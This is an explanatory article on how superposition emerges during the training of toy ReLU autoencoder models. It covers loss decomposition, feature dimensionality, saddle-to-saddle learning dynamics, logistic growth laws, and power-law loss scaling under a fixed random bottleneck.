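# How superposition forms during the training of toy models

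## The toy model and what is tracked while it trains

In superposition, a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a dog, and a network can represent it as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than m features, some of their directions overlap, and the activity of one feature changes the value read for another. Researchers care about superposition because it would explain why many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to interpret.

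Superposition is hard to observe directly in a real network because nobody has a list of the network's features in advance. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial features they chose themselves. Each network learns to compress a vector of these features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Because the features are known, anyone can see from the weights which ones the network has stored and how. The paper is mainly about finished models and covers how they develop during training only as "a brief detour", but later work has studied that development in detail.

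### The data, the model and the loss

The input is a vector x of n numbers, and each coordinate xᵢ is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The chance that a feature is active is therefore p = 1 − S. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which scales how much an error on it counts. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) instead draws values from 0 to 2 and makes all features equally important.

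The model first multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The result, h = Wx, is the hidden layer. Column Wᵢ is the direction in which the model stores feature i. The same matrix, transposed, then reads the features back out; the model adds a bias bᵢ to each output, and a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is how much of feature j ends up on output i. To reconstruct every input perfectly, WᵀW would have to be the identity matrix. This is impossible when n is larger than m, because W has only m rows.

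The loss is the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step opposite the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate sets the step size. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path of decreasing loss.

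What the trained model represents depends heavily on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden dimensions on five features of differing importance. When the features were dense, the model gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and did not represent the other three, much as in principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compression. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

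### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with n = 2 and m = 1, shows why this works. The hidden layer is a single number. Setting W = [1, 0] keeps the first feature and drops the second, while W = [1, −1] keeps both in opposite directions, an arrangement known as a digon or antipodal pair. With the second choice, h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero bias the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

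Suppose W = [1, −1], x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0. Then h = 0.8, and the first output is correctly 0.8. The second output would be −0.8 because of interference, but the ReLU sets it to 0, which is also correct. The model also reconstructs both inputs correctly when only x₂ is active. The sign of h identifies the active feature, and its magnitude gives the value. With W = [1, 1], the interference is positive, so the ReLU doesn't remove it.

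The digon fails to reconstruct the input correctly when both features are active. For the input (0.8, 0.5), the hidden number is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), so both features are off by 0.5. In general, both outputs are off by the smaller of the two input values. If the two values are equal, they cancel and both outputs are 0.

So the arrangement lowers the loss only if the features are rarely active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the case where an active feature always has the value 1. Dropping one of the two features gives an average loss of p. The digon gives 2p², because both outputs are wrong but only when both features are active, so its loss is lower whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the digon's loss is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. (A model that drops a feature can do a bit better by using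 the bias to output its average value, in which case the digon has the lower loss only when p is below one third.) Shi and colleagues also show how much the digon depends on the ReLU, since the best linear readout of h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the data.

### The loss when one feature is active

The same reasoning extends to any n and m. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once, and as S approaches 1 the inputs with no active feature or one active feature dominate. With five features at p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs are empty, 20% have exactly one active feature and 2% have more. Empty inputs only penalise positive biases. Set the biases to zero, average over the value of the single active feature, and what remains is

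L₁ = ⅓ [ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ]

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length, or norm, of column i. The ⅓ is the average of x² for x between 0 and 1. Papers put different constants in front, which shifts the height of a loss curve and nothing else.

The first sum is what Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. A feature with a zero column contributes its full importance Iᵢ to the loss, and the contribution shrinks to zero as the column grows to length 1. The second sum is interference. When feature i is active with value x, output j receives (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x, although it should be zero. If the dot product is positive, that amount stays as an error, but if it is negative, the ReLU cuts it to zero, so negative overlap adds no error. The interference term and its gradient are both zero for every angle from 90 to 180 degrees, so this loss does not push two columns further apart once they are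 at right angles.

Without the ReLU, each term in the second sum becomes (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)². Opposite directions then increase the loss as much as identical ones, and a linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

In two dimensions, four columns can avoid positive overlap by forming a square, which is two digons at right angles, but five columns cannot. In a regular pentagon with columns of length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with dot product 0.309, and two others at 144 degrees, which add nothing to the loss. At equal importance, the neighbours add 10 × 0.309² ≈ 0.95 to the bracket, nearly the same as the 1 added by keeping the square and dropping the fifth feature. Shortening the pentagon's columns a little lowers its total to about 0.80. Negative biases lower it further because they push weak positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes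 it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss, including biases, for data in which exactly one feature is active at a time.

The accuracy of the one-feature approximation depends on the expected number of active features, np, and not on p alone. At p = 0.05, a model with 400 features has about 20 active at once. Guo and colleagues work with 50 active out of 10,000. Inputs with several active features can cause errors that the formula doesn't account for. If three features lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, a single active feature is recovered exactly, but three equally active ones sum to h = 0. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can then tell the input from an empty one. Elhage and colleagues partly defend the approximation on the grounds that trained models tend to sort features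 into small groups at right angles to each other, so any one feature can interfere with only a few others.

### Feature dimensionality

To describe such groups it helps to have a number for how much room each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is column i rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, i included. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature. The denominator adds up everything that lies along the same direction. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1, and one that the model has not learned has D = 0.

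For columns of length 1 the numerator is 1 and only the angles matter:

- In a digon the other feature has dot product −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle the other two have dot product −1/2 each, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon the squared dot products are 0.095 for each of two neighbours and 0.655 for each of the two features beyond them. They add up to 1.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

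In each case the features' shares add up to the number of dimensions in use. Shi and colleagues give the general rule that the dimensionalities in a model can never sum to more than m. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls a feature's dimensionality its "capacity".

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. The feature dimensionalities they measured clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a recognisable geometric shape.

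| Figure | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Larger arrangements are often combinations of these at right angles. An octahedron, for example, is three perpendicular digons. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses a triangle in one plane with a digon perpendicular to it, which fits five features in three dimensions. The three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the two in the digon each have 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5, so a plot of dimensionalities shows two separate lines.

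Dimensionality describes the geometry of a feature, not how well the model reconstructs it. It counts negative overlap between features in full, while the one-feature loss ignores it. For example, a feature in a digon has a dimensionality of only one half, but the model still reconstructs it perfectly as long as its partner is inactive.

### Critical points, saddles and plateaus

The two-feature model also gives a picture of how training can stall. Write W = [u, v], with equal importances and zero bias. The bracket in the one-feature loss becomes

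(1 − u²)² + (1 − v²)² + 2 ReLU(uv)²

This quantity can be pictured as the height of the ground on a map with coordinates u and v. The height is 2 at (0, 0), where the model has learned nothing, and 0 at (1, −1), the digon. At (1, 0), between them, the model has learned the first feature but not the second, and the height is 1.

The gradient is zero at all three settings of the weights, which makes them critical points. Some authors call these fixed points, because gradient flow that starts exactly at one never moves. The digon is a minimum of the loss. At (1, 0), the loss rises if u changes in either direction, but falls towards the digon if v becomes slightly negative. A critical point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others is called a saddle.

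A training run almost never lands exactly on a saddle, but it slows down when it comes close to one. Suppose it arrives at u = 1, v = −0.001. The slope in the v direction is about 4 times v in size, so with a learning rate of 0.01 each step moves v only 4% further from zero. It takes about 120 steps for v to reach −0.1, during which the height drops by just 2%. In fewer than 80 more steps, v reaches −0.9 and nearly all of the remaining height is gone. On a graph of the loss, this shows up as a flat stretch, called a plateau, followed by a steep drop.

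*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes the same alternation of plateaus and rapid drops in several kinds of network, as runs pass near one saddle after another. Small starting weights usually add a plateau at the beginning, because the all-zero setting is a critical point. In deeper networks the loss can be especially flat around that point, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the escape takes. The loss curve is also flat when training has finished at a minimum, so one has to look at the weights to tell whether a plateau is due to a saddle.

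### What an observer can follow

The loss is the easiest quantity to record. Chen and colleagues compute it on the training examples, on fresh test examples, and from their exact formula, which has no sampling noise.

The lengths of W's columns and the angles between them are more useful to track than its raw entries. Rotating all the columns together changes the entries but not WᵀW or any output of the model, so two runs can have quite different matrices and compute the same function. Rotation does not change the lengths or angles. With two hidden dimensions, one can plot the columns as points in the plane and watch them move. Chen and colleagues describe each model by its column lengths, the angles between neighbouring columns, and the biases.

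A column's norm is near 0 if the model has not yet stored its feature and around 1 if it has, so the sum of the squared norms roughly counts the stored features. Guo and colleagues use a refined count, the square of the sum of the squared norms divided by the sum of the norms' fourth powers, which equals k when k columns have the same length and the rest are zero. The angles between columns show which features share space and whether their overlap is the kind that increases the loss.

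If the model does not represent a feature, the best it can do is output the feature's average value, so the bias for that feature settles at a small positive number. A clearly negative bias on a stored feature usually means that the model is suppressing positive interference, as in the pentagon.

Dimensionality combines norms and angles in one number per feature, and plotting it for all n features over time shows them changing from one geometric figure to another. It can mislead early in training because multiplying every column by the same factor leaves it unchanged. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, for example, a model with tiny random weights has a dimensionality of about 0.07 per feature even though it reconstructs nothing. Dimensionality therefore needs to be read alongside the norms. Chen and colleagues also track an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which measures how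 freely the weights can move around their current values without raising the loss.

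## Why features are learned one after another

Without the ReLU, the toy model is a linear network with one hidden layer. Theorists worked out how such networks train long before anyone used them to study superposition. Chen and colleagues point out that the best solution for the linear network is the principal components of the data, and that a hierarchy of saddle points with progressively lower loss leads to it. Training passes these saddle points in a predictable order, and the reason for that order also applies to early training in the ReLU model.

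### Modes in a linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies the network y = W₂W₁x, trained by gradient descent on squared error. It assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the network only has to learn how the inputs correlate with the target outputs. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs, and its strength σ measures how strongly the two are correlated. In the linear toy model with independent features, each mode is a single feature, and the feature's importance times its variance takes the place of σ.

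Let a₁ be the weight from a mode's input pattern into the hidden layer and a₂ the weight from there to its output pattern. If the modes don't interact, gradient flow gives

da₁/dt = a₂(σ − a₁a₂) and da₂/dt = a₁(σ − a₁a₂)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If they start equal, their product a = a₁a₂ obeys

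da/dt = 2a(σ − a)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. The product grows exponentially from its starting value a₀, but it barely changes for a long time before rising quickly and levelling off at σ. It reaches σ/2 at t = ln(σ/a₀ − 1)/(2σ). Doubling the strength of a mode therefore roughly halves the time needed to learn it, so the network learns its modes from strongest to weakest.

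The wait depends on having two layers of trainable weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, train only one matrix, and without superposition each entry of it approaches its target along a plain exponential that is steepest at the very start. (When they add a fixed bottleneck, the features improve in parallel.)

The logistic solution needs starting weights that keep the modes at right angles in the hidden layer. From random weights, the modes repel each other until they reach right angles. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output values generated from a branching tree. They also trained a network with tanh units on the same task. The logistic curves approximated learning in both networks reasonably well, although the repulsion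 and the tanh delayed learning somewhat. They cautioned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

They also described where training can stop when the hidden layer is too small for all the modes. Each choice of which modes to keep gives a family of critical points. With five modes and two hidden units, there are ten such families. Nine consist of saddles, and only the family that keeps the two strongest modes is stable.

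### From one saddle to the next

Saxe and colleagues' solution follows each mode separately. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied what the whole network does when it starts from ordinary random weights that are very small. They multiplied all the initial weights by a factor α and let α shrink towards zero.

The all-zero setting of the weights is a saddle point, so a network with a smaller initialization scale α starts closer to it and takes longer to escape. As α shrinks, the escape time grows like −ln α for a network with two weight matrices and like α^−(L−2) for one with L > 2 matrices. Ignoring constants, α = 0.001 gives an escape time of about 7 for two matrices and 1,000 for three.

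When the network leaves the first saddle, it moves as if it had a single unit in each hidden layer. All of its weights line up with the strongest mode, and training approaches another saddle, where the network has fitted only that mode. Jacot and colleagues proved this for the first stage of training, assuming one mode is strictly stronger than the rest. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with two or three weight matrices, and with probability at least one half for deeper networks.

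Jacot and colleagues conjectured that the pattern then repeats, with another wait and another fast rise leading to a saddle with two modes, and so on until the loss can't fall any further. This is hard to prove because the run might approach the next saddle from a direction that doesn't lead out again. Random starting weights rule this out at the origin, but by the next saddle the run's position is no longer random. They suggest that adding a little noise near each saddle would avoid the problem. Their experiments fit the conjecture. A network with four matrices, which they trained to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, went through three plateaus, one for each saddle it visited. According to the literature review in *The Accuracy Well* (2026), Jiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that principal components emerge in sequence from small random weights.

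When a wide network starts with large weights, training begins close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, so the plateaus disappear.

### The growth law in the toy model

The ReLU model has a growth law of the same form for a feature i with firing probability p and importance I, assuming that all biases are zero and the feature's column has no positive overlap with any other column.

Write s = ‖Wᵢ‖² for the squared norm of its column. The feature-benefit term of the one-feature loss, weighted by how often the feature is active, contributes

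p · I · (1 − s)²/3

to the average loss per input. The gradient of this with respect to Wᵢ is −(4/3)·p·I·(1 − s)Wᵢ. Gradient flow moves the column the opposite way:

dWᵢ/dt = (4/3)·p·I·(1 − s)Wᵢ

The column gets longer without turning. Since ds/dt = 2Wᵢ · dWᵢ/dt, the squared norm obeys

ds/dt = (8/3)·p·I·s(1 − s)

This is again the logistic equation. The factor s appears because the model uses each column twice, once to write the feature into the hidden layer and once to read it out, so a short column weakens its own gradient. Writing k for (8/3)·p·I and s₀ for the starting value, the solution is

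s(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1)e^(−kt))

and s reaches 1/2 at t = ln(1/s₀ − 1)/k.

Suppose three features have importances 1, 0.7 and 0.49, and all start at s₀ = 0.0001, so their columns have length 0.01. The logarithm is 9.21 for all three, so their learning times differ only because their importances do. In the table, one unit of time is 3/(8p), and the step counts assume p = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.01.

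| Importance | Time to s = 1/2 | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 6,900 |
| 0.7 | 13.2 | 9,900 |
| 0.49 | 18.8 | 14,100 |

When the most important feature reaches s = 0.5, the next one is at 0.06 and the last at 0.009. The features are learned in a clear order, but their rises overlap, so the loss curve has no real plateaus. A feature of importance 1 takes about 4.4 time units to go from s = 0.1 to s = 0.9, which it reaches at t = 11.4. By then the feature of importance 0.7 has passed s = 0.1, at t = 10.0.

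Smaller starting weights separate the steps because they lengthen the wait before each rise without changing how long the rise takes. For these importances, the most important feature finishes its rise before the next begins only if s₀ is below about 4 in a million. At s₀ = 10⁻¹², the halfway times are 27.6, 39.5 and 56.4, and almost nothing changes between t = 30 and t = 36. Theorists like the limit of vanishing starting weights because it turns overlapping rises into distinct steps.

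A feature's random starting weights affect when it is learned much less than its importance does. The feature of importance 0.7 would need a starting squared norm about 16 times as large to be learned at the same time as the feature of importance 1. Firing probability affects learning time in the same way as importance, so a feature that is active half as often takes twice as long to learn.

In one set of experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. By the growth law, the last feature would take almost 900 times as long to learn as the first, even with a dimension free for it. So if a feature's column is near zero at the end of a run, the model may do better without that feature, or it may have needed more time to learn it.

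### Identical features

If all features have the same importance and firing probability, they share the same k. If their norms also start out equal, the norms would all grow along the same curve, and the loss would fall in a single step.

Random starting norms are not quite equal, but they affect when each feature is learned only through their logarithms. A feature whose squared norm starts ten times smaller reaches the halfway point 2.3/k later, which is about half the length of the rise. In 30 dimensions, the squared norms of random Gaussian columns typically differ from their average by only about a quarter, which shifts the halfway time by roughly 0.25/k. Zhang and colleagues saw the corresponding effect in simulations of linear networks. When they made all the modes equally strong, only the initial plateau remained, and the network then learned all of them at once.

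So if a model with identical features shows further drops in the loss, an order of importance can't be the cause. They have to come from competition for directions. Adding the interference term of the one-feature loss to the calculation, with equal importances and zero biases, gives

dWᵢ/dt = (4/3)·p·I·[ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ ]

The sum pushes column i away from every column that has positive overlap with it. Saxe and colleagues' equations contain the same kind of repulsion, but without a ReLU, negative overlaps contribute too, and the modes end up at right angles.

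While all columns are short, the repulsion is negligible, because it contains a product of three small quantities and the growth term contains only one. The columns therefore keep their random starting directions until they have grown long enough for the repulsion to turn them.

A lagging column's growth depends on how much room is left. If a lagging column lies 30 degrees from a learned column of length 1, repulsion exactly cancels its growth along the learned column, but its growth at right angles continues at the full rate. The lagging column therefore turns away from the learned one and becomes long only about 1.4/k late, provided that nothing else occupies the direction it turns toward.

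Suppose four features already form a square in two dimensions, and a short fifth column lies between two of them. The squares of its cosines with those two neighbours add up to 1 at any angle, so growth and repulsion cancel. A pentagon would have a lower loss than the square, but the fifth column can't start growing exponentially until the other four shift or the biases change. The features in Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiments were all equally important, so the plateaus they recorded at polygon arrangements need an explanation of this kind.

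### Where the growth law stops holding

The assumption of zero biases fails almost at once. The bias of an unlearned feature moves to the feature's average value, which is p/2 here and 1/(2c) in Chen and colleagues' data with c features. At p = 0.05, the bias approaches that value at 15 times the growth rate k, so it reaches it while the column is still tiny.

This hardly changes the speed of growth. The bias accounts for the feature's average, so the column only has to account for its variance, and at p = 0.05 growth is about 4% slower. The effect on interference is larger, because an output that rests at 0.025 instead of 0 is unaffected by the ReLU until negative interference pushes it below zero. Until then the model is linear, so negative overlap increases the loss as much as positive overlap does, and a digon has no advantage. The linear theory therefore literally describes the earliest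 part of training, when the growth law holds however many features are active at once, because the errors from independent features add up.

A negative bias can stop growth altogether. If bᵢ is below −s, a single active feature can't push its own output above zero, so no gradient flows back through that output to lengthen the column. Chen and colleagues found families of critical points like this, where an unlearned feature has an arbitrary negative bias and a short column that can point in any direction. The time to reach s = 1/2 is undefined for a feature that starts there.

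Later in training, the number of active features also matters. Once the ReLU clips some outputs, the interference from several active features no longer splits into separate contributions, and how one column grows depends on the lengths and angles of many others. The growth law then gives at best a rough timescale.

It also assumes small starting weights and plain gradient descent. Guo and colleagues start every column at length 1, so their runs skip the growth phase and begin with the competition for directions. They also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Under Adam, a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step, so the waiting times in the table wouldn't apply.

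### General theories of stagewise learning

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to explain stagewise learning without solving each kind of network separately. Zhang and colleagues build their theory on two facts about the units of a layer, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. First, a critical point of a narrow network is still a critical point, and often a saddle, when it is embedded in a wider network. Second, some sets of weights, which they call invariant manifolds, make a wide network behave exactly like a narrower one, and gradient flow that starts in such a set never leaves it. A training run that stays close to an invariant manifold approaches a saddle, slows down near it, and leaves near another manifold on which the network has one more effective unit.

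What keeps the run close to these manifolds depends on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights:

- If the output is linear in those weights, different directions grow at different exponential rates, and the data determine the order. Extra units make little difference.
- If it is quadratic, as in a simplified form of attention, growth resembles dv/dt = v², and the unit with the largest starting weights runs away from the others. Making the modes equally strong shortens the plateaus but doesn't remove them, while adding units shortens them because the best starting values then lie closer together.

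The toy model fits the linear case. Its hidden layer is linear, its columns at first grow exponentially, and a feature's importance matters more than a favorable initialization. It also has the invariant manifolds, because the gradient of its loss with respect to W is always W multiplied by another matrix. So if all the columns lie on one line through the origin, gradient flow keeps them on that line. Not every network has this property. Zhang and colleagues give tanh networks as a counterexample, in which the weights align early in training but nothing keeps them aligned, and the run need not approach the next saddle.

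In other respects the toy model falls outside the theory. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics of two-layer networks with separate input and output weights and no nonlinearity after the output, whereas the toy model uses one matrix for both and puts a ReLU at the end. A more basic difference is that each step in the theory brings another hidden unit into use, and the toy model's hidden units are its dimensions, not its features. A model with two hidden dimensions can therefore take at most two such steps. If its loss drops again after both dimensions are in use, the network is rearranging features within the same space, which the theory doesn't describe.

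*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict when each drop in the loss comes and how large it is. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. During a plateau, the active neurons stay fixed while each dormant neuron independently turns to maximise its utility, a measure of how well it would reduce the remaining error. Utility also determines how fast the neuron grows, and the first neuron to reach a size of order 1 becomes active. All active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new error for the dormant neurons to reduce. An active neuron can become dormant again during this adjustment.

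In the simplest case, a neuron activates once its accumulated utility reaches −ln of its starting norm. The toy model's growth law contains the same logarithm. Kunin and colleagues tested their method on a network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). They encoded the numbers with a pattern of three cosine waves whose coefficients were 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the three frequencies in that order, close to the predicted times.

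They prove that their procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights approach zero for diagonal linear networks, in which every input has its own pair of weights. A toy model without interference is close to this, since each feature has its own column, which serves as both its input and output weights. There is still no proof for two-layer networks in general. The procedure requires small starting weights and an activation function that is zero at zero, and the toy model's linear hidden layer can satisfy both. But it also requires the neurons' contributions to add up at the output, so that each neuron is affected by the others only through the remaining error, and this no longer holds once the final ReLU starts setting negative values to zero.

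In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at the origin. They show that along the fastest way out, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as any other, so a single direction tends to dominate in the deeper layers. This resembles the first stage of the training path that Jacot and colleagues describe, but the result covers only the escape from the first saddle.

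All these results rely on starting weights that are small or close to an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues find that as the starting scale grows, the plateaus gradually shorten, though for a while the network still learns simpler solutions first. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that incremental learning can persist at ordinary starting scales, where one component may grow at the expense of another. The proof covers targets that depend on the input through a few orthogonal directions. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, the columns can't all be orthogonal, so the competition for directions continues after the early growth ends.

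## When a fixed bottleneck makes features learn together

If some features are more frequent than others, a model without superposition learns the frequent ones first, even when it has only one matrix to train. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Zixin Jessie Chen and colleagues found that when the features already overlap, they improve together, and the loss falls at a rate that hardly depends on the data.

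### The teacher and the student

The input has N = 1,024 features, and the hidden layer has K dimensions (N and K are the n and m of the toy model). Feature i is active with a probability proportional to i^−a, so a larger a makes the later features rarer. The probabilities add up to 1, so inputs have one active feature on average. At a = 1.1, the first feature is active in 18% of inputs and the last in fewer than one in 10,000. Active features take values between 0 and 1.

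A fixed "teacher" multiplies each feature i by a strength i^−b, and the "student" has to reproduce the result. The student's output is

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

The K × N matrix W has random columns of length 1 that never change. Training adjusts only the K × K matrix B and the bias, using gradient descent on squared error with fresh data at every step. At K = 512, the dot product of two random columns is typically about 0.04 in size, so every feature overlaps slightly with all the others, unlike in a digon or a pentagon.

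The comparison model has no superposition. It has K = N, the identity matrix in place of W, and no ReLU or bias, so its output is Bx.

### The loss without superposition

If B starts near zero, it stays approximately diagonal, and each diagonal entry sᵢ learns one feature independently of the rest. Let λᵢ be the average of xᵢ², which is a third of the feature's probability, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Gradient flow gives

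dsᵢ/dt = λᵢ(i^−b − sᵢ), and so sᵢ(t) = i^−b (1 − e^(−λᵢt))

The feature's frequency sets the speed. The total loss is

L(t) = (1/6) Σᵢ i^−(a+2b) exp(−(2/3) t i^−a)

This formula leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Including it would rescale the time and the loss but would not change the exponent.

At any moment, the exponential factor is close to 0 for frequent features and close to 1 for rare ones. The boundary between learned and unlearned features lies where t · i^−a is about 1, at feature number t^(1/a). Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the features beyond it. Replacing their sum by an integral gives

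L ≈ ∫ i^−(a+2b) di, from t^(1/a) to infinity, which is proportional to (t^(1/a))^−(a+2b−1)

The loss therefore falls as t^−α, with

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

The strengths affect how much loss lies beyond the boundary but not how fast the boundary moves. The derivation requires a + 2b > 1 and applies in mid-training, when the boundary is far from both ends of the list.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
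|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| a = 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Ten times as much training then lowers the loss by only 19%, and halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training. The boundary moves quickly, passing eight times as many features for every tenfold increase in training. But the frequencies fall so slowly that most of the loss always comes from features the boundary hasn't reached.

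Chen and colleagues trained the comparison model for a range of a and b, and the fitted exponents matched the formula. At a = 1.1, however, the exponent doesn't describe the visible slope of the loss curve. The integral includes infinitely many features, and those after the 1,024th would contribute nearly half of its starting loss. With only 1,024 features, L(t) halves between t = 10 and t = 100. Adding back the constant contribution of the missing features recovers the exponent of 0.09. Chen and colleagues fit the form c·t^−α + L₀, in which the constant L₀ can supply that contribution.

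### The loss with superposition

With K below N, the fitted exponent was close to 1 for every combination of a and b that Chen and colleagues tried, at K = 128, 256 and 512. Their loss curves include values of a as low as 0.5, where the frequencies fall too slowly for the formula without superposition to apply at b = 0. They describe the change from 0.09 to 1 as a more than tenfold acceleration. That is a ratio of exponents, so it doesn't mean the student reaches a given loss in a tenth of the time.

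Superposition also does not raise the exponent for all data. The formula for the model without superposition gives an exponent of 1 at b = 0.5, whatever a is, and more than 1 for larger b. The experiments stop at b = 0.5, but if the exponent with superposition stayed at 1 for larger b, the student with overlapping features would have the smaller exponent.

An exponent of 1 doesn't prove superposition either. Chen and colleagues extended their derivation to other frequency distributions and found that exponentially falling frequencies also give an exponent of about 1, with no overlap. Frequencies that fall linearly to zero give an exponent of 2. Fits to the exact theoretical loss gave 0.98 and 1.98, respectively.

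They also plotted the loss of each feature separately. Without superposition, the curves fall one after another, from the most frequent features to the rarest. With superposition, they stay at similar levels and fall together. This is the most direct evidence that the order of learning has changed, but each feature's loss includes interference from other features as well as error in reconstructing the feature itself. The same frequent features interfere with every output, so the curves may fall together partly because the student is learning to suppress that interference.

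In the middle of training, the student with K = 512 had a lower loss than the theoretical curve for the full-width model, even though its matrix B has only a quarter as many weights. By then, the full-width model has learned the frequent features almost perfectly but hasn't started learning the rare ones. The student with superposition has its error spread over all the features, and for a while its total error is lower.

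This advantage is temporary because the full-width model can bring its loss to zero, whereas the narrow student's loss levels off at a plateau set by its width. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the plateau fell as K^−1.30 between K = 32 and K = 512, so doubling the width lowered it by a factor of about 2.5. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a loss roughly proportional to 1/K under strong superposition, which would make the factor about 2. Chen and colleagues consider the two results close, although the exponents differ by about 0.3, much more than the fitting error of 0.01.

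Narrow students take less compute to train but stop improving sooner, so the best width, K, depends on how much compute is available. Chen and colleagues measured compute as t × K² and found that the best K nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

### Do mixing and equal gradients explain it?

Chen and colleagues attribute the parallel learning to the random matrix W, which spreads every feature across all the hidden dimensions. Because W's columns have equal length, no feature gets a larger projection than another. Each entry of B therefore receives a signal from both frequent and rare features, so the student can't learn them one at a time.

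Two calculations for a student without ReLU or bias support this account. In the first, W divides the features into K groups and gives all the features in a group the same direction. The student then learns each group at a rate equal to the number of features in it times the sum of their variances. Sharing a direction speeds up learning because the gradients add, but the student can no longer tell the features in a group apart.

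In the second calculation, W is random and N is much larger than K. Averaged over all possible W, every direction in the hidden layer has the same variance, and all of B converges at the same rate, which is (N/K)² times the average variance of a feature. At a = 1.1 and K = 512, all but about the 32 most frequent features would converge faster than in the comparison model.

A single rate can't fully explain the result, though, because it would make the loss fall exponentially rather than as a power law. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation accounts for the exponent, which they say appears only with the ReLU and the bias. They call the origin of the 1/t law "mostly elusive" and leave deriving it as an open problem.

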